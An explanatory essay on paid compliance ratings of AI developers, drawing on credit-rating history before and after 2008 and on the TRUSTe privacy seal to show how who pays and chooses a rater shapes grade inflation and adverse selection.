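# Commercial compliance ratings of AI developers: who pays for the grade and what it is worth

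## Who grades AI developers, and who pays them

Companies, hospitals and government departments mostly buy artificial intelligence (AI) from a developer, the firm that trained the model inside the product, and they must decide whether to trust that model without being able to inspect it. Many rely on a commercial compliance rating, which is a grade, certificate or report about the developer or its product that an outside organisation issues and somebody pays for. These organisations are called rating intermediaries, or raters. Raters have worked for decades in bond markets, online privacy, pollution control and software security, with mixed results, and a similar industry now exists for AI.

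A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient records can try the product for a few weeks and count the errors its staff notice. The staff cannot see how the developer guards the records, or whether its engineers found a serious fault last month and released the model anyway. Economists use the term "credence attribute" for a quality that customers cannot judge even after using a product. *AI Certification* (2021) adds the "Potemkin" attribute, which outsiders cannot identify without inside information. Much of what matters about a model's safety is a Potemkin attribute, and developers volunteer little of it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) scored developers on how much they disclose and found that the average had dropped from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that drop may come from changes to the index, since the 2025 edition added new indicators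 and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

Fortune (2026) reported a survey of companies buying AI in which a third of respondents said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test new tools.

If purchasers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, the careless one has an advantage. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this adverse selection, in which the careful developer bears the cost of safety work while its rival makes the same claims for less. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, so they have a stake in the remedy. Economists call such a market a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car, and Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) created a small one in the laboratory for *When Life Gives You AI*. In each of ten rounds, participants either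 made a decision themselves, such as whether a hotel review was fake, or handed it to one of ten AI systems, some of them lemons. Participants with no information about quality used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. Participants who saw each system's accuracy score but not its data-quality score avoided lemons well enough to offset a doubling of the number of lemons in the market, though the benefit shrank once lemons dominated.

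So a rater has something useful to sell, even if its grade covers only part of what matters. But in the experiment, the researchers wrote the labels themselves, and nobody had paid to make a bad product look good.

### Six things that look alike

A developer's website may display several kinds of evidence side by side, and they differ a great deal in who stands behind them.

| Product | Who issues it | What the reader gets |
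|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The developer | The developer's own account of its model or its safety work |
| Questionnaire answer | The developer, at a purchaser's request | Replies to the purchaser's list of questions |
| Attestation | An independent accountant | A signed opinion on whether the company's statement about itself is fair |
| Certification | An outside body | A finding that a product or organisation meets a published standard |
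| Risk score | A data or software firm | A number or letter calculated from documents and outside data |
| Technical test | Anyone with enough access to the model | Measured results on set tasks, for one version of the model |

Many firms use questionnaires to assess their suppliers, but few fully trust the answers. RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute surveyed 154 professionals who manage supplier risk. At 81% of their firms, at least three quarters of suppliers claimed perfect compliance with the firm's security requirements, but only 14% of firms were highly confident that suppliers did what they claimed. RiskRecon sells an alternative to questionnaires, so the figures call for some caution, but complaints that questionnaires are unreliable are common.

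"Attestation" in the table can mean any of three services that American accountants offer. Journal of Accountancy's *New possibilities when performing attestation services* (2022) describes them. In an examination, the accountant gathers enough evidence to give an opinion. A review involves less work and ends in a weaker conclusion. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out a list of steps and reports the findings without giving an opinion. A purchaser who looks only for an accounting firm's name on the cover won't know which service was performed. The company under examination usually hires the accountant itself, as with SOC 2, a security report that many software suppliers show their customers.

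Standards bodies use "attestation" more broadly, for any formal statement that someone has shown the requirements to be met. *What is certification?* (2021), published by the International Accreditation Forum (which closed at the start of 2026), defines certification as attestation by a third party. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry that reproduces the international definition, notes that an attestation does not by itself give anyone a legal guarantee.

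A "third-party" assessor can be paid by the developers it assesses. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, uses the term for an assessor that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. It defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, so a certifier that earns all its income from developers' fees can qualify, as long as the developers do not control it. The vocabulary covers conflicts of interest separately, under impartiality.

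Raters also need checking, and in AI this work has barely started. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government counted more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in Britain, a market worth about £1 billion a year, and conceded that the quality of what they sell is unclear. People working in AI assurance could get certificates of competence, but UKAS, the national body that vets certifiers, had not accredited any of the issuers. UKAS has been developing accreditation for firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. A British consortium launched in June 2026 has a voluntary code of ethics among its first tasks, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

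### When a pass means something

A grade carries a safety signal if it should change a reader's estimate of how likely or severe harm is. Many grades carry no such signal.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 suppliers are unsafe, and a rater passes 99% of the safe suppliers (792) and 95% of the unsafe ones (190). Of the 982 suppliers that pass, about 19% are unsafe. A purchaser who pays for the ratings and picks at random from those that passed has therefore reduced the chance of choosing an unsafe supplier only from 20% to about 19%. If a stricter rater passes the same 792 safe suppliers but only 30% of the unsafe ones (60), 852 suppliers pass and the chance falls to about 7%.

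A pass multiplies the odds that a supplier is unsafe by the pass rate among unsafe suppliers divided by the pass rate among safe ones. For the lax rater that ratio is 0.95/0.99, so close to 1 that a pass barely changes the odds. For the strict rater it is about 0.3.

Both raters could issue identical certificates, which wouldn't show how often each rater passes unsafe suppliers. A purchaser can estimate that rate only if someone independently inspects a sample of the suppliers that passed, or if enough of them go on to cause harm. The calculations also apply only to the systems, model versions, sites and dates that the rater covered, so a pass for last spring's model is weak evidence about this autumn's.

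Fraud could explain why 95% of unsafe suppliers would pass, but it is often enough that the rater asks for documents, which cost less than making a model safe. For example, a certificate might bring a developer $500,000 in extra sales, while writing the required policies costs $50,000 and repairing a dangerous fault in the model costs $5 million. A developer that considers only the money will write the policies and not repair the fault. A careful competitor will write the policies too, and both will pass. The first developer's approach is checklist compliance, which means meeting the listed, documentable requirements without reducing the risk they were meant to reduce. If the rater instead attacked the model itself and based the grade on the results, the policies would not help, and the developer would have to spend the $5 million to pass.

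Checklists can still be useful. If the list requires a second person to approve every download of patient records, and the rater checks that staff follow the rule, then compliance removes some risk. The problem arises when the rater reads the rule but doesn't check whether staff follow it.

### The hope that markets will govern AI

Some researchers expect a great deal from these grades. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue that insurance, auditing, purchasing rules and investors' due diligence can work alongside regulation to push developers towards safety. They use a standard formula for the value of a risky project, E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the spread of possible outcomes and λ is the decision-maker's dislike of that spread. With an expected return of 10, a spread of 8 and a λ of 0.5, an AI project is worth 6. If reliable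 information cuts the spread to 4, the project is worth 8. A developer that can show lower risk should therefore win more contracts and raise capital more cheaply, and its rivals should copy it. The sums at stake are large. One percent of the assets of hedge funds, private equity, sovereign wealth funds and American pension funds is about $330 billion, while the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $46 million to AI safety in 2023, although they concede that the two figures are not comparable. They want standardised disclosure, partly to prevent "safety washing", and they do not think that market forces alone can protect society.

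I̶t̶ is a reasonable case with a soft spot in the middle.

The formula counts only the decision-maker's own returns unless somebody adds harm to outsiders. An inflated grade also narrows the spread a purchaser perceives as much as an honest one does, at least until something goes wrong. The value of a grade therefore depends on whether the rater has reason to be honest.

### Whom the rater fears losing

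Under **rated-party-pays**, which bond markets call issuer-pays, the developer buys its own grade and the rater fears losing the developer's business. A developer can also go rating shopping, approaching several raters and using the most favourable grade. Grades can suffer even without corruption. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013), in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, model a rater whose effort nobody can observe, and find that it works less hard and makes larger errors when the rated firm orders the rating than when investors do. In their model, competition between raters reduces effort further by lowering fees. Ratings are also less accurate for products with a short track record, which is a problem for AI models that developers replace every few months.

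Under **purchaser-pays**, the rater fears losing its subscribers, who want to hear about problems. But grades are easy to share, and each purchaser would rather read one that somebody else bought. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, conclude that the arrangement is efficient if it overcomes this free-riding, and otherwise produces too little information. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh find a different inefficiency, with investors ordering ratings even when the information is not worth its cost.

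A serious argument for having developers pay comes from *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017), which shows that an honest certifier informs buyers better when sellers pay. In their model, only the seller of a good product buys a certificate, so buyers also learn something when a product has none. When buyers pay, they learn nothing about a product that hasn't been checked, and the certifier sets its fee to keep them as unsure as possible because it profits from their doubt. This result assumes that the certifier never passes a bad product, which in the arithmetic above means a pass rate of zero among unsafe suppliers. The worry about developers' fees is that they raise this rate.

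Evidence from bond ratings favors neither agencies paid by issuers nor agencies paid by investors. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three agencies that charge issuers with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. Of the three, Standard & Poor's was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate.

An **insurer** that pays for the grade wants it to be accurate because the insurer also pays the claims, and Brundage and colleagues think this makes insurers natural employers of auditors. The rater then fears losing the insurer's business. But the insurer doesn't pay for harm that the policy excludes or harm above its limit, so it has no financial reason to care about either.

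Donors fund much of the current work on assessing advanced AI, and developers pay for some of it. A donor-funded rater fears losing its grant, and a donor who gives out of worry about AI may not mind a grade that is too harsh. A developer can still put pressure on such a rater without paying it, because assessors need access to future models, as Brundage and colleagues point out, and may soften their findings to keep it.

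Where **government** pays, through taxes or an industry levy, the rater fears losing its contract, licence or budget. Its grades may then change with politics, becoming lenient while ministers want the industry to grow and strict after an accident. Brundage and colleagues review most of these options but recommend none, because there is too little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

### Four questions about any grade

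The payer's identity, then, settles less than the usual complaint about conflicts of interest suggests. A purchaser weighing a grade needs four separate answers:

- Who selects the rater?
- Who pays it?
- What evidence does it see?
- What does a wrong grade cost it?

Developers can pay for ratings without choosing the raters, though people tend to conflate the two because a developer that pays usually also chooses. If developers pay into a common fund and a regulator assigns the raters, the industry still provides the money, but no developer can punish a harsh rater by hiring another.

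A rater that takes no money from developers but sees only their public web pages may be honest and still miss a fault that the engineers have already found. Paying for a private inspection does not guarantee full access to the evidence either. The UK government reports that firms under audit may withhold information to protect commercial secrets, or because they do not recognise the risks their systems pose.

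The cost to the rater of a wrong grade is the hardest of the four to get right. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh make the rater's fee depend on how the rated project turns out, which they also interpret as a stand-in for reputation. With AI, the harms that purchasers most want to avoid may be rare or slow to surface, so a careless rater could collect fees for years before anyone notices. Fees of this kind can also make raters slow to admit mistakes. In their two-period model, the strongest incentive for a careful first rating is to pay the rater only if it never has to revise that rating. A rater that has already made a mistake then has little to gain from looking again.

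## Credit ratings before and after 2008

Bond raters have been paid both by the purchasers of ratings and by the parties they rate, and a century of records shows how each arrangement worked. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and the rater grades how likely the borrower, called the issuer, is to repay it. Standard & Poor's (S&P) grades run from AAA down to D, which means the bond is already in default.

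### From manuals to invoices

In 1909 John Moody assigned letter grades to most of America's listed railroad bonds and sold them to investors in a book. No law required anyone to consult it, and public information explained most of the grades. Even so, *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) finds that when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, investors then demanded a higher return for holding it, so they were evidently learning something from the grades. By 1924 three competitors had entered the business.

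In 1936 federal bank regulators restricted banks to bonds that the rating manuals listed as "investment grade", today BBB− or better on S&P's scale. Banks then had to know a bond's grade whether or not they trusted it. State insurance regulators and federal pension rules later made similar use of ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created an official category for raters whose grades counted for regulatory purposes, the nationally recognised statistical rating organisation (NRSRO), and immediately admitted Moody's, S&P and Fitch. The economist White (2013), in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*, calls this use of ratings in regulation "regulatory reliance".

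The rating agencies began charging issuers at around the same time. S&P started with cities and other municipal borrowers in 1968, Moody's began charging companies in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974. The conflict of interest was obvious enough that a New York Times reporter asked an S&P vice president about it in 1968, and he denied that there was one.

White says nobody has thoroughly explored why the raters switched, but offers two likely reasons. Photocopying had become cheap, so many investors could use a manual that only one had bought. Issuers also needed a grade before banks and insurers could consider their bonds, so they were willing to pay for one. Other accounts also cite the 1970 bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad, which frightened lenders and made sound borrowers look for a way to reassure them.

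### What happened to the grades

Moody's switched to charging issuers four years before S&P did, so for a time one rater charged issuers and the other charged investors while both graded the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this to test the effect of the fee by comparing the two raters' grades on corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's grades were higher until July 1974, when S&P began charging issuers. S&P's grades then rose until the gap disappeared. Since Moody's had changed nothing in 1974, a general improvement in bonds cannot explain the rise.

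S&P's grades rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. That lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving it $51,000 a year in 1974, or $222,000 in 2010 dollars. S&P raised its grades only where the conflict of interest was likely to be greatest. In the published version, Jiang and colleagues measure this by higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

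*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same switches but finds that raters became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default once issuers paid them. On this reading, S&P had been too harsh while investors paid, and the rise in its ratings was partly a correction. An issuer that hires a rater has reason to share more information with it, which could explain the gain in accuracy. It could even explain why weaker borrowers' ratings rose most, since those borrowers have the most to explain. It is harder to see why ratings would have needed larger corrections where the rater expected larger fees. The two findings are compatible if issuer payment led to both better information and some generosity, and in the 1970s the better information may well have mattered more.

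For ordinary corporate bonds, the arrangement then held up for decades. White finds no noticeable case of a major rater giving way to an issuer on corporate, municipal or government bonds, and in the 1990s the raters had a reputation for toughness. They were slow to downgrade, however. All the major raters kept Enron at investment grade until five days before it went bankrupt in 2001, and Lehman Brothers was still rated investment grade on the morning of its bankruptcy in 2008. But raters were already slow in the 1930s, when investors paid, and they are also slow to raise grades. White attributes the delay to a policy of ignoring changes that may soon reverse.

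### How honest raters produce inflated grades

Skreta and Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) shows how ratings can be inflated without anyone cheating. In its model, each rater makes an honest estimate of a security's quality. The estimates are right on average, but some are too high and some too low. The issuer collects several, publishes the highest and discards the rest. Investors who don't account for the discarded estimates then overvalue the security.

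An issuer needs a top grade from only one rater. Suppose three raters each mistakenly give a bad security the top grade 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that none of them errs is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the issuer of a bad security can get a top grade about 49% of the time.

Complexity matters because raters mostly agree on simple bonds. If each rater rates such a bond too high only 2% of the time, an issuer who shops among three raters has only about a 6% chance of finding one that does.

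Shopping also makes a published grade less reliable. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 securities, 200 are bad, and each rater gives the top grade to 90% of the good ones and, by mistake, to 20% of the bad ones. If every issuer must use one assigned rater, 720 good securities and 40 bad ones get the top grade, so about 5% of top-graded securities are bad. If issuers can shop among three raters whose errors are independent, about 799 good securities and 98 bad ones get it. The bad share about doubles, to 11%, even though no rater has become less careful or less honest.

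Raters that share data and methods tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect of shopping is smaller than this. If all three always made the same mistakes, issuers would gain nothing from shopping, nor would investors from a second opinion.

Requiring issuers to publish every grade they obtained would help a good deal, because an AAA given by mistake would appear next to two lower grades. If the agencies made their mistakes independently, all three would give a bad security the top grade less than 1% of the time.

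### When a rater inflates on purpose

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, add a rater that is willing to lie if lying pays. An issuer buys a grade only if it likes it, so an honest bad grade earns the rater nothing. An inflated grade earns the fee, but the rater loses future business if investors find out. In simplified form, the rater inflates when

*f* > *p* × *L*

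where *f* is the fee, *p* is the chance of exposure and *L* is the profit on future business that exposure would destroy. With a fee of $1 million and $20 million of future profit at stake, the rater stays honest as long as the chance of exposure is above 5%.

All three quantities can move in the wrong direction together. The model by Bolton and colleagues includes trusting investors, who take grades at face value. They make an inflated grade more valuable to the issuer, so the rater can charge more for it. In a boom, there are probably more trusting investors, and fewer bad securities default, so the rater is less likely to be exposed. The model therefore predicts that raters inflate most in good times, when investors are least inclined to check.

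A large repeat customer changes the calculation again. If an issuer threatens to take $8 million of future business elsewhere, *f* is $8 million, and the rater needs a 40% chance of exposure to stay honest. Defenders of paid ratings often point out that a rater depends on its reputation and must think of the long run, which is true, but the fees it expects from that client are also part of the long run.

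There is evidence that generous grades bring in business. In 2010 Moody's and Fitch moved their American municipal grades onto the scale they used for companies. They made the change openly and for a respectable reason, but it raised many of the grades. *Do Rating Agencies Benefit* finds that the two raters' clients then paid lower interest, and that the raters collected larger fees and gained market share.

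A rating agency's owners can influence its ratings, as its customers can. Two shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) find in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to companies in which those two had important investments, and that the gap grew with the size and length of the investment.

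Becker and Milbourn tested whether more competition improves ratings, a remedy politicians had suggested for years, in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* They used Fitch's growth from a minor rater into a serious rival of Moody's and S&P, comparing grades across industries as its share rose faster in some than in others. Where Fitch gained share, the two older firms' grades rose, matched bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting default. This fits the inequality, because a rater that expects to lose customers to a rival anyway has less future profit to protect. Bolton and colleagues also find that two raters can serve investors worse than one, because issuers can shop between them.

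White nevertheless wants more competition. He hopes for new kinds of advisers that win investors' attention, whereas Fitch was competing for issuers' business. Whether more raters help depends on whether they have to satisfy investors or issuers.

The chance of being found out may matter most. Elamin's *Believe Only What You See* models a rater that issues grades repeatedly. No equilibrium exists in which the rater reveals what it knows if nobody can ever verify a grade, but a sufficiently patient rater tells the whole truth if each grade has some chance of being verified, however small. Elamin uses this difference to explain why the same firms succeeded in rating ordinary bonds but failed with mortgages.

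### The mortgage securities

In the late 1990s banks began selling large volumes of residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS) that carried no government-linked guarantee. A bank pooled hundreds or thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the homeowners' payments. It divided the claims into layers called tranches, and the junior tranche took the first losses. If a $100 million pool has a $20 million junior tranche, the senior investors lose nothing until losses pass $20 million. The rater's main decision was how large the junior tranche had to be for the senior tranche to earn AAA. If it accepted $10 million instead of $20 million, the bank could sell $90 million of AAA securities rather than $80 million, and investors accept lower interest on AAA securities. Banks also pooled tranches from many such deals into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which they divided into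 tranches again.

Almost everything about this market encouraged inflated grades more than the market for ordinary bonds did. Thousands of companies and governments issue ordinary bonds, so no single issuer is worth much to a rater, and analysts with access to public accounts can spot a suspicious grade. White reports that about a dozen issuers accounted for 80–90% of RMBS. Rating these securities was also more profitable, and the public usually could not see the data on the underlying loans. In terms of the inequality, the fees at risk were large and the chance of exposure was small.

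From 2000 to 2007 Moody's gave AAA (which it writes Aaa) to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash. In 2006 it was handing out about 30 of these grades every working day, and it eventually downgraded 83% of that year's. S&P did no better. White cites International Monetary Fund figures for securities that banks issued between 2005 and 2007 and S&P rated AAA:

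| Type of security | Downgraded by June 2009 | Downgraded to below investment grade |
|---|---|---|
| RMBS | 63% | 52% |
| CDOs | 90% | 80% |

The grades were badly wrong, but the figures don't establish why, and the raters had an innocent explanation. American house prices rose by about 125% between 1997 and 2006. A homeowner who lost a job could sell at a profit and repay the loan, so even risky loans rarely caused losses. Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored mortgage company, lost only 0.01% a year on its mortgages from 1999 to 2005. Its loans were mostly to sound borrowers, but a rater using a model based on data from such years would have given generous grades no matter who was paying. White accepts that this optimism would have inflated RMBS grades anyway, and concludes that pressure from issuers inflated them further.

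In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), Griffin and Tang looked for rating problems that model errors could not explain. For 916 CDOs, they compared the AAA tranche that a leading rater's model supported with the one the rater approved, which was often larger. Such adjustments can be sensible, since models leave things out, but these were hard to explain by any likely omission. They were largest where the model had allowed the smallest AAA tranche, and the CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. If the staff had been correcting the model's errors, the adjusted deals should have done no worse than the others.

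The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends issuer-pays even for RMBS and CDOs, noting that those with lower grades defaulted more often over ten years than those with higher grades. The grades were therefore in the right order, which might have helped an investor choosing between two tranches. But investors and regulators also relied on the grades to indicate how likely default was. If a rater gives its top grade to securities with a 20% chance of default and a lower grade to those with a 60% chance, it ranks them correctly but still badly misleads buyers of the top grade.

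Many buyers had little reason to object to an inflated grade. From 2002, American banks could hold private residential mortgage-backed securities rated AA or better against capital of 1.6% of their value, the same as for securities from the government-sponsored enterprises. A bank that wanted the higher return on a risky security without holding more capital needed the high grade as much as the issuer did. Buyers are not a reliable check on a rater when its grades also determine what the law requires of them.

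### What the reforms changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 sought to end this permit by ordering federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and write their own standards of creditworthiness. Banks must now judge for themselves whether a bond issuer can pay, though they may still consult the ratings.

The order did not cover state insurance regulators, who still rely heavily on ratings. Most bonds that American insurers hold get their regulatory grade automatically from a recognised rater, without review by the regulators' own analysts. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) puts the share at roughly 80% of insurers' fixed-income securities. In March 2025 the regulators' national association proposed closer oversight of private ratings used this way, which go only to the party that commissioned them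 and anyone that party shares them with. KBRA's *Private and Public Ratings* says that the firm applies the same methods and controls to private and public ratings and that only the distribution differs. But distribution greatly affects the rater's incentives, since raters kept ordinary corporate ratings honest partly because outsiders could check them.

Congress also considered taking the choice of rater away from issuers. Under the plan, a board would keep a list of qualified raters and pick one at random for each new structured security. The issuer would still pay and could hire more raters, but it would not choose the first. Researchers have since tried random assignment with factory pollution auditors. White, one of the economists who proposed the idea, acknowledges its drawbacks. The board would have to decide which raters were competent, judge new rating methods and set the fees. If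 politicians gained control of the board, raters would start working to please it. The SEC sent Congress a study of the plan in December 2012 and has never adopted it. In 2009 it had already adopted a weaker measure, which requires an issuer that hires one NRSRO for a structured security to make the underlying data available to the others.

Bolton and colleagues proposed a simpler system in which issuers pay before they see the grade and raters must publish every grade they produce. Paying upfront means a rater keeps its fee even if the grade is bad, and mandatory publication stops issuers from hiding bad grades. But an issuer can still choose a different rater next time.

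The government also sued S&P in 2013, accusing it of fraud in its mortgage ratings, and S&P paid about $1.5 billion in 2015 to settle that case and related ones. Moody's settled with the Justice Department and a group of states for $864 million in 2017. The settlements came eight to ten years after the downgrades began, and both firms earned well in the meantime. Moody's made an operating profit of $1.1 billion in 2012 alone. A penalty that distant would have had very little influence on an analyst rating a tranche in 2006.

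Purchaser-paid raters have not filled the gap. In 2013 Egan-Jones was the only NRSRO that charged investors alone, and two others that had done so were moving to issuer-pays under new owners. Egan-Jones has had conflicts of its own. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) finds that it tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns, which suited investors who, like the mortgage buyers, wanted those returns without the capital charge. On August 12, 2026 the SEC declined to let the firm register as a rater of asset-backed and government securities. Egan-Jones (2026) said it had applied at clients' request and expected to be able to address any concerns.

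The SEC now inspects the raters every year. Its newest staff report is dated April 2026 (SEC, *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*). These reports summarise the examinations and discuss competition, transparency and conflicts of interest (SEC 2025). Examiners are limited in what they can do about a bad rating, because the 2006 law that set up this oversight bars the SEC from influencing either the ratings or the raters' business models. The industry has also stayed concentrated. S&P accounts for half of all ratings and Moody's for nearly a third, according to figures Egan-Jones takes from an SEC annual report.

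### Which parts apply to AI

The market for rating advanced AI developers is more like the one for rating mortgage securities than the one for rating corporate bonds. A handful of firms train the most capable models, so losing one client could cost a rater a large part of its income. The products are complex enough that competent assessors can disagree, so a developer can shop for a better grade. New models appear every few months, and each brings another fee that the developer can threaten to take elsewhere. Much of the evidence stays inside the company, so outside analysts can't use it to challenge a grade.

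Regulators do not yet rely much on compliance ratings of AI developers. Some legislators want to give private verifiers' findings legal weight. If they succeed, buyers may start to want the certificate more than the information in it, as banks did with credit ratings.

Mistakes are easier to count in credit ratings than in compliance ratings, because bonds default often enough for outsiders to keep score. If a rater gives 1,000 bonds a grade that should mean a 2% yearly chance of default, investors expect about 20 defaults in a year. If they see 40, they know within a year that something is wrong. This protection is weaker than it looks when defaults cluster. Ratings of mortgage securities seemed fine until house prices fell and thousands of the securities failed together, but even then, everyone could see how wrong the raters had been.

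Suppose a rater certifies that each of five AI developers has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, when the true chance is 1 in 100. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is then 60%, compared with 95% if the rater had been right. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore only weak evidence of which figure is correct. In the inequality, *p* is close to zero as long as a catastrophe is the only thing that can expose the grade as wrong.

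Lesser AI failures, such as leaking data, giving dangerous instructions and breaking down under attack, happen often enough for people to count them, and a second tester can repeat the first one's measurements on the same model version. A rater whose grade predicts these failures can build a record much as a bond rater does. But its record on data leaks would be weak evidence of how well it judges catastrophic risk, just as investors could learn very little about the mortgage tranches from decades of sound corporate ratings.

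## Privacy seals and factory pollution audits

Investors learned how badly raters had graded mortgage securities only when the securities failed. Researchers have tested two other kinds of paid grade without waiting for such a failure, by checking how certified websites behaved and by measuring factory pollution again after the auditor had left. In both industries, the rated party normally chose and paid the rater, as bond issuers do.

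### The TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe started in the 1990s as a non-profit that certified websites' privacy practices. The companies behind it hoped that a private seal would keep them from being regulated by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. In 1999 the FTC endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive rules.

A site certified by TRUSTe paid up to $7,999 a year and displayed the seal where customers hesitate, on registration forms and checkout pages. TRUSTe's sales material quoted a client that credited the seal with an increase in registrations. In return, the site had to publish a privacy policy, report on its own practices and take part in a complaints procedure. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, points out that many of the rules repeated existing legal duties, such as letting people unsubscribe from marketing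 emails. The rules did not limit how much email a site could send, or stop it from offering software that contained spyware. TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. It received 3,416 user complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

Edelman studied how certified sites behaved using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software tested websites automatically. The software entered a fresh email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed each download on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman matched the results for about half a million popular sites with the member lists of TRUSTe and a smaller rival, BBBOnLine.

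| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for each site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail an automated test than plain pages. One certified site, Maxmoolah, promised "free" gifts, and a single registration there brought 485 emails a week.

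### Why the badge attracted the wrong sites

A pass from a lax rater means almost nothing, but TRUSTe's seal gave visitors reason to be more suspicious of a site. By Edelman's counts, untrustworthy sites were 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to hold the seal (0.38% versus 0.17%).

Adverse selection among applicants can produce this result. A shop that customers already trust gains little from a badge, while a site that makes its money from junk mail may gain a great deal. If the rules do not force the junk mail site to change its business, both pay only the fee, so the junk mail site has more reason to apply.

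Suppose 250 of 10,000 sites are untrustworthy, and 10% of trustworthy sites apply for a seal, compared with 30% of untrustworthy ones. The rater then has 975 trustworthy applicants and 75 untrustworthy ones. If it approves them all, 7.1% of certified sites are untrustworthy, against 2.0% of the rest. If it rejects two thirds of the untrustworthy applicants (50 of 75) and none of the trustworthy ones, 2.5% of certified sites are untrustworthy, which is the average for all sites, so the seal still carries no information about whether a site is trustworthy.

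Edelman suggests that a worthless seal can keep selling because some consumers learn slowly, which lets dubious newcomers benefit for years from the reputation of the respectable early members. TRUSTe's old member lists fit this explanation. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. But Edelman had no tests from the earlier years, so he had to judge past members by their later behaviour.

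BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year. But it applied about three dozen rules on privacy policies and site practices, and it required sites to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record on complaints. Edelman concludes that its seal had some positive value, but the evidence is thin. Finding three bad sites instead of an expected seven could be luck, and his estimate for sites with forms or downloads is in the opposite direction, though neither result is statistically significant. Still, the gap between the two seals in the table is too wide to be chance, which suggests that two raters can take the same kind of fee and certify different kinds of client. BBBOnLine was the stricter of the two, but it did not prosper. It had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the privacy programme to newcomers.

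TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, that every successful applicant had to make changes first, and that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. The last point has some force, because much of what SiteAdvisor tested lay outside the seal's scope. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. But few visitors to a checkout page know what a seal covers, and TRUSTe conceded that it "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy".

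TRUSTe added that two of the four sites Edelman had singled out were no longer members and that it had listed a third by mistake. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah had held its certificate for at least 13 months and that some of the mistaken listings had stayed up for 17 months or longer.

### The skipped reviews

In November 2014 TRUSTe settled FTC charges that it had deceived consumers. Its website said it reviewed every certified company each year, but the FTC alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had also let clients go on describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. It paid $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its certification process, and the FTC (2015) made the order final the following March.

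TRUSTe (2014) replied that the lapse affected only clients on multi-year contracts and less than 10% of its scheduled reviews, and that it had since fixed the process. Its chief executive said that over 90% of those clients had two-year contracts, so TRUSTe had reviewed most of them every other year, according to *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC for failures in its privacy* (Privacy Laws & Business, 2014).

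If both figures are right, TRUSTe had more than 10,000 reviews to do in seven years and did most of them. That is a better record than the number of skipped reviews suggests, but a review done on time is worth little if the reviewer mostly accepts the client's own account. The FTC's case concerned broken promises, and a rater that accurately describes a lax standard hasn't broken any. The penalty was also small, at less than $200 for each skipped review, when a single client could pay almost $8,000 a year.

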